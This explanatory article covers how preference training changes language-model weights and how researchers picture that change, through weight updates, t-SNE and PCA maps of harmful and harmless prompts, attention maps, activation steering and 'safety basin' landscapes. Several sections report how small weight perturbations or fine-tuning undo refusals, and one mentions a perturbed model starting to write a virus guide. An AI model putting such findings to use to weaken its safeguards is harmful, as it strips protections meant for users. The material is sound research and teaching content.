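# Seeing what preference training does to a language model's weights, and why it is rarely drawn

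## Weights, activations and preference training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens so far. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once training ends. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus. They then align it, which in practice means training it further to make its answers more helpful, safer or more often correct. One family of alignment methods, preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the answers that people or a scoring model rank higher.

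Every round of training changes a model's weights, and anyone with the model from before and after can compute the change by subtraction. Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025) remarked in *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* that few researchers have drawn this change. Many of the usual pictures show activations instead, which are a different kind of number.

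### One matrix, one input

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar blocks through which a vector for each token passes. Most of a block's weights sit in a few matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, count six: four in the attention part (W_q, W_k, W_v and W_o) and two in a feed-forward part, the MLP. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, a single attention matrix has 12,288 rows and as many columns, or about 151 million numbers. Its job is to multiply a vector. At a size that fits on the page:

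```
W · x  =  | 2  1 | · | 1 |  =  | 2·1 + 1·2 |  =  | 4 |
          | 1  3 |   | 2 |     | 1·1 + 3·2 |     | 7 |
```

The four numbers in W are weights. The output (4, 7) is a pair of activations, numbers the model computes for this input. If the input is (2, 0) instead, the activations become (4, 2), but W stays the same.

In a real block, three of the attention matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. A fourth matrix, W_o, then mixes the combined values, and the MLP transforms the result further. The proportions in which the values are combined are activations, because the model computes them afresh for every text, although many writers call them "attention weights".

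The model turns the activations from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It is written π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for all the weights. In their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) build every alignment method on this quantity.

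### A model as a point, an update as an arrow

The entries of W, written in a row as (2, 1, 1, 3), are the toy model's coordinates in a space with four axes, one for each weight. This space is called the model's parameter space, and GPT-3's has 175 billion axes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training, so it corresponds to one point in parameter space. The sequence of points from a run's checkpoints is called its trajectory.

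Training moves the point in small steps. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write one step of plain gradient descent as Δθ = −η∇L. The loss L measures how badly the model does on the training examples, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. The steps between two checkpoints add up to the weight update ΔW, an arrow from the earlier point to the later one that doesn't show the path taken between them.

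Suppose some training changes the toy matrix like this:

```
  before            ΔW               after
| 2  1 |   +   |  0.2   0.1 |   =   | 2.2  1.1 |
| 1  3 |       | −0.1  −0.2 |       | 0.9  2.8 |
```

The same input (1, 2) now gives (4.4, 6.5) where it gave (4, 7).

The **norm** of the update, or its length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which here is √0.10, or about 0.316. The norm of the original matrix is √15, or about 3.87, so the update's norm is about 8% of the original's.

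The **cosine** compares the directions of two updates, regardless of their lengths. Suppose a second training run produced an update with rows (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.1). Multiplying the matching entries of the two updates and adding the results gives 0.08. Dividing that by the product of the norms, 0.10, gives a cosine of 0.8. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. The two updates have the same norm, so a plot of norms would show no difference between them.

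**Singular value decomposition** (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. For this update one can find the pieces by trying inputs. Multiply ΔW by (1, 1) and the result is (0.3, −0.3), a vector 0.3 times as long as the input and pointing elsewhere. Multiply it by (1, −1) and the result is (0.1, 0.1). The two inputs stand at right angles and so do the two outputs, which is what an SVD requires, so the strengths (the singular values) are 0.3 and 0.1:

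```
ΔW  =  |  0.15   0.15 |   +   | 0.05  −0.05 |
       | −0.15  −0.15 |       | 0.05  −0.05 |
         strength 0.3           strength 0.1
```

The **rank** of a matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero strength, which here is two. The squared strengths add up to the squared norm (0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10), so the first piece accounts for 90% of it. That piece alone shifts the input (1, 2) by (0.45, −0.45), while the full update shifts it by (0.4, −0.5). In a matrix with 12,288 rows, even the slightest noise makes every strength nonzero, so how fast the strengths fall off is more informative than the rank.

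### LoRA, or low rank by design

Much fine-tuning leaves the original matrices unchanged. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), Hu and colleagues freeze the pretrained matrix W and learn an addition BA, so the layer computes (W + BA)x. B has r columns and A has r rows, so BA has rank at most r. The stronger piece above is a LoRA update with r = 1, where B is the column (0.15, −0.15) and A is the row (1, 1). No choice of B and A with r = 1 could produce all of ΔW. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the pretrained one when training begins. LoRA also scales BA by a constant factor α/r.

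With 4,096 inputs and outputs and r = 8, the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. For GPT-3, adapting only the query and value matrices with r = 4 shrank the checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Smaller checkpoints make it easier to save a long trajectory, which is why Galatolo and colleagues trained with LoRA. But a LoRA update has low rank whatever the training data contain, so finding low rank in such a run is not evidence about preference training.

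### From imitation to preferences

A freshly pretrained model continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives this example. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer the question by imitating good answers. Developers collect prompts with such answers and train the model to make each answer token more probable. The loss is the sum of −log π_θ over those tokens, the same formula as in pretraining but applied to different text.

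People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a good one. A **reward model** is a network trained on such comparisons that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption here, the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If y_w scores 2 points higher than y_l, that probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the reward model often starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer on top. It is then another point in almost the same parameter space, and its training also traces a trajectory there.

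The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference's. The penalty therefore restrains the model's outputs but puts no direct limit on the length of ΔW. Two models can be far apart in parameter space and still behave identically. For example, reordering the hidden units of an MLP and rearranging the next matrix to match changes the weights but not the outputs.

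Proximal policy optimisation (**PPO**) is the classic algorithm for this step. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each token. The advantage is the amount by which the reward exceeds that prediction. PPO also limits each update by clipping. In the *Tülu 3* project, described below, the clipping range was 0.2, so PPO stopped raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it was more than 1.2 times as probable as when the model wrote it. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, point out that PPO can need four models in memory at once, and they found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs. They argue for REINFORCE leave-one-out (**RLOO**), a simpler method that needs no value model. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the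 mean reward of the others. For example, three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 6 get advantages of −3, −1.5 and +4.5.

Direct preference optimisation (**DPO**) drops the separate reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-limited objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turn that round and the reward becomes β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the language model alone:

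```
L(θ) = − E[ log σ( β·log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )
                 − β·log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]
```

E is the average over a dataset of prompts x, each with a preferred answer y_w ("w" for win) and a rejected answer y_l ("l" for lose). π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the frozen copy it started from. β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference, and σ is the same function as before. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6, the loss falls to 0.31.

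The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops further. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows that the preferred answer's probability can drift down in real runs. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a "squeezing effect": pushing down an already unlikely answer moves probability towards whatever was most likely before, which may not be the preferred answer. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

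In the strict sense, preference optimisation means learning from ranked answers, either by using PPO or RLOO against a reward model trained on comparisons, or by using DPO or one of its variants.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (**RLVR**) differs from preference training because nobody ranks answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented recipe for post-training Meta's Llama models, kept the reinforcement learning objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks answers. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0. The roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

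Most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimisation (**GRPO**), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Like RLOO, it uses no value model and compares answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 2 and 6 become about −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39. Lambert shows that without the division the result equals RLOO's up to a constant factor. GRPO is easy to confuse with RLVR, which refers to the source of the reward rather than the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a learned reward model, and Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR with PPO.

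Much of the evidence on how training changes weights comes from RLVR runs on mathematics and code. Only measurements on preference runs can show whether the same patterns appear when a model learns from preferences.

Real models also go through several kinds of training in a row. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, alternated SFT with reinforcement learning, and its last stage mixed automatic checks with preference rewards. Some 2026 recipes train a group of specialist models and then distil them into one. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of such a final model gives an arrow that combines the changes from every stage. *Tülu 3* provides separate checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, so the arrow from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint shows only the effect of preference optimisation. Between those two checkpoints, the 8-billion-weight model's win rate on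 AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 12.4% to 33.5%, while its average safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

A picture of the weights might help answer four questions about an arrow like that:

- How much changed? The norm of ΔW gives a first answer, for the whole model or matrix by matrix.
- In which direction did the weights move? Cosines and singular vectors bear on this.
- Along what path did they get there? Two endpoints are not enough, and someone has to have saved checkpoints along the way.
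- With what effect on behaviour? For this one has to run the models, because nothing in the entries of ΔW, taken alone, indicates that the chat score would rise and the safety score fall.

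## Pictures of activations and attention

The most common picture of an aligned language model is a scatter plot in which each dot stands for a prompt. To make one, a researcher runs a few hundred prompts through the model and saves the vector of activations at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the prompt. Papers usually call this vector a hidden state. In a model with 7 billion weights, it has about 4,000 entries, so the researcher has to reduce the vectors to two dimensions to plot them.

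Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the cloud onto two straight axes. The first is the direction in which the points vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. Points that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the cloud, but distant points in the cloud can overlap in the plot. With t-SNE, the other common method, even points that are far apart in the plot can be close together in the cloud.

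### How t-SNE makes a map

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed the method to keep each point's close neighbours close, which a flat projection often fails to do. The algorithm first turns distances into probabilities. It centres a bell curve on each point i and computes the probability that i would pick another point j as its neighbour:

```
p(j|i)  =  exp( −d_ij² / 2σ_i² )  /  Σ_k exp( −d_ik² / 2σ_i² )      (k ≠ i)
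```

Here d_ij is the distance between the two points in the original space, and σ_i is the width of the bell curve. Suppose the other points lie at distances 1, 2 and 5 from i. With σ_i = 1, their probabilities are about 0.82, 0.18 and 0.000005. With σ_i = 2, they are about 0.58, 0.40 and 0.03.

The user sets these widths indirectly, by choosing a **perplexity**. This is 2^H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of i's neighbour probabilities, and it works as a smooth count of neighbours. The narrow curve in the example has a perplexity of 1.6 and the wide one 2.2. For every point, the algorithm searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity, so the curve is narrow where points are crowded and wide where they are sparse. Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50.

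Each pair then gets a single joint probability, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. Because of this averaging, an outlier i affects the layout even when p(i|j) is near zero for every other point j.

Next the algorithm scatters n map points at random near the centre of the page and computes similar probabilities for them, with a different curve:

```
q_ij  =  (1 + D_ij²)⁻¹  /  Σ_(k≠l) (1 + D_kl²)⁻¹

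cost  =  Σ_ij  p_ij · log( p_ij / q_ij )
```

D_ij is the distance on the page. Gradient descent moves the map points to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, the same quantity used to keep a policy near its reference model in reinforcement learning. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps in their experiments. The divergence is high when close neighbours end up far apart on the page, but low when distant points end up close together.

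The curve for the page is a Student t-distribution, which has much heavier tails than a bell curve. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a page has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can be equally far from one another, but on a page only three can. If the page also used a bell curve, points that are moderately far apart would be crushed together in the middle. The heavier tails let them spread out. For a similarity of one hundredth of its maximum, the bell curve exp(−D²) requires a distance of 2.1 on the page, whereas the t-distribution requires almost 10.

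### Sizes and gaps in the map

These two devices make the maps readable, but they also make sizes and distances on the maps unreliable. Adapting the width to each point's surroundings evens out differences in density. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and they appeared about the same size.

The gaps between clusters are no more reliable. In another of their tests, with three clusters of 50 points each, one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another. The map showed this at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equidistant. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. They also drew 500 points at random from a single 100-dimensional bell curve, and at a perplexity of 2 the map showed what looked like distinct clumps.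 A different random start can also change the layout, because the function being minimized has many local minima.

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that t-SNE maps are good for finding groups, outliers and near neighbours, but unsuitable for comparing distances, densities or the separation of labelled classes. The paper also reviews 136 visual analytics papers. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them, often for unsuitable tasks, and over 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The finding on labelled classes matters for alignment research, where a typical figure colours harmful prompts red and harmless ones blue to show how far apart they are. A t-SNE map can show whether the two groups mix, but it tends to exaggerate the distance between them.

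### Harmful and harmless prompts

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) comes close to a before-and-after picture. It uses t-SNE (perplexity 30, 3,000 steps, one fixed random seed) to map the hidden states of normal and malicious prompts in the pretrained model Llama-2-7b and in its chat version, with one map for each of the 32 layers. In most of the chat models in the study, a clear boundary between the two kinds of prompt appeared after 8 or 9 layers, but t-SNE did not separate them well in the base model.

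According to the same study, t-SNE is generally less sensitive than simple classifiers trained on the same hidden states. A base model's activations may therefore distinguish the prompts even when a map doesn't show it clearly, so the maps don't establish that alignment taught the model to tell them apart. Llama 2's chat version also went through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

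PCA plots suggest the same thing. *HSF* (2024) plotted the last token's hidden state in the last layer and found that aligned models separated harmful from benign queries much better than WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, a model without safety alignment. However, it fitted the axes separately for each model, so distances can't be compared between plots. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) handles this better by fitting one pair of axes to all four of its groups, which makes their positions comparable. The groups are the hidden states for 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts, recorded just before the reasoning starts and again just before the answer starts.

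### Attention maps

An attention map is a grid with a row and a column for each token of a text. Each cell gives the share of the row token's attention that goes to the column token, so every row sums to 1. Each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention in a transformer layer) has its own grid, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 maps for a single prompt.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, a tool that makes such maps easy to browse. It draws lines between tokens, thicker where the attention is stronger, and can show all heads at once as thumbnails. In one example, Vig gave the early language model GPT-2 a sentence about a doctor and a nurse. In one head, "She" attended mostly to the nurse and "He" to the doctor, which suggested a gender bias in how the model resolves pronouns.

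Researchers were already disputing that year whether such a map explains an output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer. The words with the most attention often weren't those that mattered most by other measures, such as how far the prediction moved when a word was deleted. Shuffling the attention, or constructing a very different pattern, often left the prediction nearly unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model's attention can't be treated as a separate part and swapped out after training. They trained whole models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention. This was possible, but a simpler network guided by the new attention patterns did worse than one guided by the original patterns. On some datasets, uniform attention worked about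 as well as learned attention, so there was little for attention to explain.

An example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a head places 0.9 of its attention on one token, whose value vector is (0.1, 0), and 0.1 on another, whose value vector is (0, 5). The contributions are (0.09, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the token with a tenth of the attention contributes over five times as much, which the attention map doesn't show. If the two value vectors were identical, any split of the attention would give the same result. So an attention map accurately records where a head reads, but it is a poor guide to how much each token matters to the output.

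By 2025 interpretability researchers were largely treating what information an attention head moves and why it attends where it does as separate questions. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) follows information through a model while holding the attention patterns fixed, and it lists not explaining those patterns as a limitation. Anthropic's follow-up that year, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, breaks each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to.

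Recent safety studies tend to plot the outputs of attention heads rather than where the heads attend. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), for example, used t-SNE to map the output of one attention head. Harmful and safe prompts separated at every layer, including the earliest, while prompts from a reasoning task were much harder to tell apart. The paper infers that a model may refuse based on shallow features computed early, without reasoning about harm.

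### Comparing activations before and after preference training

Two 2026 studies with four authors in common run the same prompts through a model before and after preference training and measure the difference layer by layer.

*SPINAL* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used 512 prompts and five model families: Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Qwen. One of its two measures tracks how much the model's prediction shifts from one layer to the next. Each layer's hidden state is multiplied by the model's output matrix, which gives the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. The distance between two neighbouring layers is 2·arccos(Σ√(p·q)), where p and q are their probabilities for each token. If one layer gives two tokens 50% each and the next gives them 90% and 10%, the distance is about 0.93. The distance ranges from 0 for identical predictions to π for predictions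 with no overlap.

The other measure, α, summarises how fast the singular values fall off in a matrix of hidden states from many prompts at one layer. Das and colleagues report that in the last ten layers of the aligned models, α rises and the distances shrink. They conclude that DPO acts mainly on these layers, sharpening the representation and settling the prediction, and leaves earlier layers largely unchanged.

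This conclusion has two problems. The paper's abstract defines α as the steepness of the fall-off, but its instructions for computing α define it as one divided by the steepness. By the second definition, a larger α means a slower fall-off, the opposite of the sharpening the paper reports. Das and colleagues also fixed the last ten layers as their window in advance, so the summary figures can't show whether other layers changed more. They recommend sliding the window along the model as a future test.

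The combined score also doesn't match its printed components. It is a weighted sum of the alignment change, the smoothness of the path through the last layers and the share of the training gradient that falls in those layers. For Phi-2, the printed components give about 0.44, but the printed score is 0.779. Even with the last two terms at their maximum, the total would be only 0.57. This makes the reported correlation of −0.85 between the score and compliance with harmful requests hard to interpret. The correlation also pools five base models with five aligned ones, so much of it reflects aligned models refusing more.

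Das and colleagues call the pattern a correlate of alignment and make no causal claim. Their evidence comes from models with roughly 1.3 to 13 billion weights and mostly from DPO-style training. They warn that using other prompts or another token position could change the measurements and even the ranking of the models.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) pointed to a different part of the network. It compared one pair of models with 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, and used a regression to predict the gain in reward from how far each layer's activations had moved. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. The regression method, LASSO, sets most coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears that the change is concentrated in one layer. Swapping activations between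 the two models gave better evidence for the middle layers, though the study used only a small subset of its dataset.

In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models on 20,439 prompts, each pair being a model with 7 or 8 billion weights before and after preference training. Their main measure, torsion, concerns how a layer turns the vectors that pass through it. They compute the covariance between the hidden states at one layer and the next, a square matrix M, and keep only its antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. The norm of this part is the torsion at that layer. It would be zero if the layer only stretched every vector by the same factor, because M would then be symmetric. They look for the layer where preference training raised torsion most.

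| Model pair | Mean peak layer | Standard deviation over prompts | Shift on safe prompts | Shift on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.6 | 0.8 | 0.0059 | 0.0042 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 30.1 | 1.1 | 0.0061 | 0.0042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 13.4 | 0.0024 | 0.0016 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2 | 3.1 | 0.0078 | 0.0045 |

Saha and colleagues read the peaks as specific to each architecture. But Tülu 3 8B is built on Llama 3.1 8B, so those two rows share an architecture and a pretrained starting point, and their peaks still lie ten layers apart. Llama's standard deviation of 13.4 is also odd, because peaks spread evenly over all 32 layers would give about 9. The higher value means that most prompts peak near one end of the network or the other, and few peak near layer 20. The Mistral result conflicts with the claim in *SPINAL* that preference training acts mainly on the last ten layers.

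In all four pairs, the changes were larger on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. One would expect the opposite if preference training had only added a refusal mechanism. Saha and colleagues suggest that refusals may follow much the same route through the network each time, while a helpful answer to a safe prompt involves more of the network, but they haven't tested this.

All these shifts are tiny, between 0.002 and 0.008 against a baseline torsion of about 0.97 to 0.99, and the paper lists their size among its limitations. Comparing a model with itself gave differences below 0.0001, so numerical noise doesn't explain them. But that comparison doesn't show how much the same amount of unrelated training would have changed torsion. Saha and colleagues add that their results come from a single benchmark, that prompts with shared templates aren't independent, and that high torsion in a layer doesn't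 show that the layer causes aligned behaviour.

*GRAFT* covers the same benchmark as *MENTIS* and reports several identical figures, but the two differ widely on the size of one effect. Moral concepts such as justice shift slightly more than factual ones in *MENTIS* (1.74 against 1.47), but 20 to 46 times as much in *GRAFT*. The two may be using different versions of torsion, since both define more than one. If so, the size of the effect depends heavily on the version used.

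### Labels, interventions and the choice of prompts

Activation studies are so common partly because the prompts come with labels. Researchers know whether each prompt was written to be harmful or harmless, so they can colour its dot in a plot accordingly, but the entries of a weight matrix have no such labels.

Activations are also easy to change. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, changed them in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, without any training. One way to find a direction for a behaviour is to average the hidden states of prompts that show it and subtract the average of those that don't. Another is to compare the output matrix's rows for tokens typical of different behaviours. One then adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model writes. Gemma always wrapped its JSON output in code fences. Adding a direction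 of the second kind in layers 20 to 25 removed them every time, whereas none of 100 random directions of the same length did.

This test matters because a clean separation in a picture can mislead. Galeone and colleagues also asked the model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 on, a simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly. But when they added the direction between the group averages, the model refused less often and made up more answers. The directions that detected invented things were almost at right angles to the one that produced refusals, with cosines of 0.12 and −0.06. Instruction tuning hardly changed the first cosine, which was 0.1197 before and 0.1200 after.

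In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always split a few hundred prompts perfectly, whatever labels they are given. A perfect split is therefore meaningful only on prompts the classifier hasn't seen, which is why Galeone and colleagues tested their classifier on held-out questions.

Even held-out prompts may share quirks with the rest of their dataset. *False Sense of Security* (2025) rewrote malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure. In PCA plots of the hidden states, the rewritten prompts landed near the malicious ones in all three models, though they should have landed near the benign ones if the hidden states reflected harm. Prompts from new datasets formed their own clusters. At least some of the boundaries in such plots may therefore reflect how people phrase harmful requests in a particular dataset.

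The points in an activation plot can also move without any change to the weights. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) plotted harmful and harmless queries with and without a safety prompt, a short instruction placed before the query. The safety prompt moved both kinds of query in a similar direction, towards refusal, and didn't clearly make them easier to distinguish. The model was the same in every case, so an arrow between two clusters in such a plot may have nothing to do with training.

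Conversely, the weights can change without moving any of the dots. The stronger piece of the toy update from the previous section, with rows (0.15, 0.15) and (−0.15, −0.15), shifts the output for the input (1, 1) but not for (1, −1). If all the chosen prompts produced inputs along (1, −1), a before-and-after picture of the activations would show no change.

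## Loss and safety landscapes around a trained model

A landscape plot shows how a model's score changes when a researcher moves its trained weights a small distance in some direction. The score may be the loss on a dataset or the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Since 2024, several groups have used such plots to explain why a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

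### Slices through parameter space

Parameter space has far too many axes to draw, so researchers plot only a slice, meaning a straight line or a flat plane that passes through the model:

```
f(a)     =  L(θ + a·δ)
f(a, b)  =  L(θ + a·δ + b·η)
```

Here θ is the model at the centre and L is the score. The directions δ and η each have one number per weight, and a and b set how far to move along them. For the toy model with weights (2, 1, 1, 3) and the direction δ = (1, 0, 0, −1), setting a = 0.1 and b = 0 gives a model with weights (2.1, 1, 1, 2.9).

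Every point in the plot is a different model that someone has to run on the test data. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) mostly used grids of 51 by 51 points, or 2,601 models. For ResNet-56, a small image classifier, one grid took about an hour on four GPUs. The highest-resolution plots had 251 by 251 points, or 63,001 models.

Language models are much slower to test, especially if they have to write out answers. Testing 80 prompts at each point of a 20-by-20 grid requires 32,000 answers, and a 51-by-51 grid would require 208,080. Many language-model landscapes are therefore coarse grids or single lines.

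### Why the directions need rescaling

Suppose a tiny network computes v · max(0, u·x), with one weight u before its hidden unit and one weight v after it. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 changes nothing about its outputs. A landscape plot can nevertheless make the two versions look very different:

| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After adding 0.1 to both weights | 1.1 · 1.1 = 1.21 | 10.1 · 0.2 = 2.02 |
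| After adding 10% to both weights | 1.1 · 1.1 = 1.21 | 11 · 0.11 = 1.21 |

The second version appears far more sensitive when the steps are equal, but the difference vanishes when the steps are proportional to the weights. Transformers can be rescaled in the same way, since multiplying the value matrix W_v by 10 and dividing W_o by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

Li and colleagues' solution is **filter normalisation**. They draw a random direction d from a bell curve and then rescale it piece by piece. Each piece belongs to one filter, the set of weights that feed a single neuron (a row of the matrix, in an ordinary layer):

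```
d_row  ←  d_row / ‖d_row‖  ·  ‖θ_row‖
```

At a = 0.1, every row then moves by a tenth of its own length.

One of their experiments shows how badly an unscaled plot can mislead. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line through the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. This fitted the popular theory that solutions in wide valleys generalise better. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, the large-batch solution lay in the wide valley, although small batches still gave the lower test error.

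The size of the weights caused the reversal. Training with small batches takes more steps per pass through the data, so the weights grow more without weight decay and shrink more with it. A move of fixed length across the plot changes small weights by a larger fraction, so the valley around them looks narrower. With filter normalisation, the differences in sharpness became much subtler, and the sharper-looking solutions had higher test error.

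### The line between two models

One can also choose the direction from one model to another instead of a random one. The points on this line are weighted averages of the two models, θ(a) = (1 − a)·θ + a·θ′, with the first model at a = 0 and the second at a = 1. If the loss rises in between, there is a **loss barrier**. Its height is usually defined as the largest amount by which the loss at a point on the line exceeds the average of the two models' losses, taken with the same weights.

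A barrier between two models doesn't prove that they have learned different things, because even models that behave identically can have one between them. For example, a network with two hidden units that computes v₁·max(0, u₁x) + v₂·max(0, u₂x) returns x for every input when u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1). Swapping the two units gives u = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), and the network still returns x. Halfway between these two settings, every weight is zero, so every output is zero. If the task is to return x, the squared error for the input 1 is 0 at both settings and 1 at the midpoint.

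In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew such a line from the pretrained model Llama-2-7B to its chat version. They gave each model on the line harmful requests and measured the share it answered, called the attack success rate. As expected, the chat model refused far more often than the base model. More surprisingly, the rate stayed flat around the chat model, where the averaged models were just as safe.

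The same plot includes false refusals from the base model. With the chat version's prompt format, the base model repeated safety phrases from the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message), and the scoring program counted them as refusals.

### The safety basin

The flat stretch led Peng and colleagues to look in random directions. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. They rescaled each random direction layer by layer, so that a = 0.5 moved every layer by half its own length. This is cruder than rescaling row by row, and Li and colleagues had found a case where layer-wise scaling made the worse of two solutions look flatter.

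All four models stayed about as safe as before within some distance of the centre, beyond which the attack success rate rose almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a **safety basin**. It also appeared when they used another set of requests and when they replaced the phrase list with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight one.

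Sample answers from the 7-billion-parameter model along one random direction show how its behavior changes near the edge of the basin. At a = −0.25, the model still solved a simple arithmetic problem but began to write a guide to making computer viruses. At a = +0.25, it refused the virus request but didn't solve the arithmetic problem. At a = ±0.5, it answered both with gibberish, which the phrase list counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. The outermost parts of such a plot therefore mostly show that the model is broken, while the region around −0.25 shows a real loss of safety.

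To compare models, the paper reduces each landscape to one number, the **VISAGE** score:

```
VISAGE  =  average of ( 100 − S(a) )     for a between −0.5 and 0.5, where S(a) < 100
```

S(a) is the attack success rate in percent, and the paper averages the result over three random directions. A higher score is meant to indicate a safer neighbourhood.

| Model | Attack success, unchanged model (520 requests) | VISAGE, usual system prompt | VISAGE, no system prompt |
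|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38% | 90.40 (with Llama 2's prompt) | 81.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.19% | 85.32 | 80.68 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 (elsewhere 73.26) | 73.56 |

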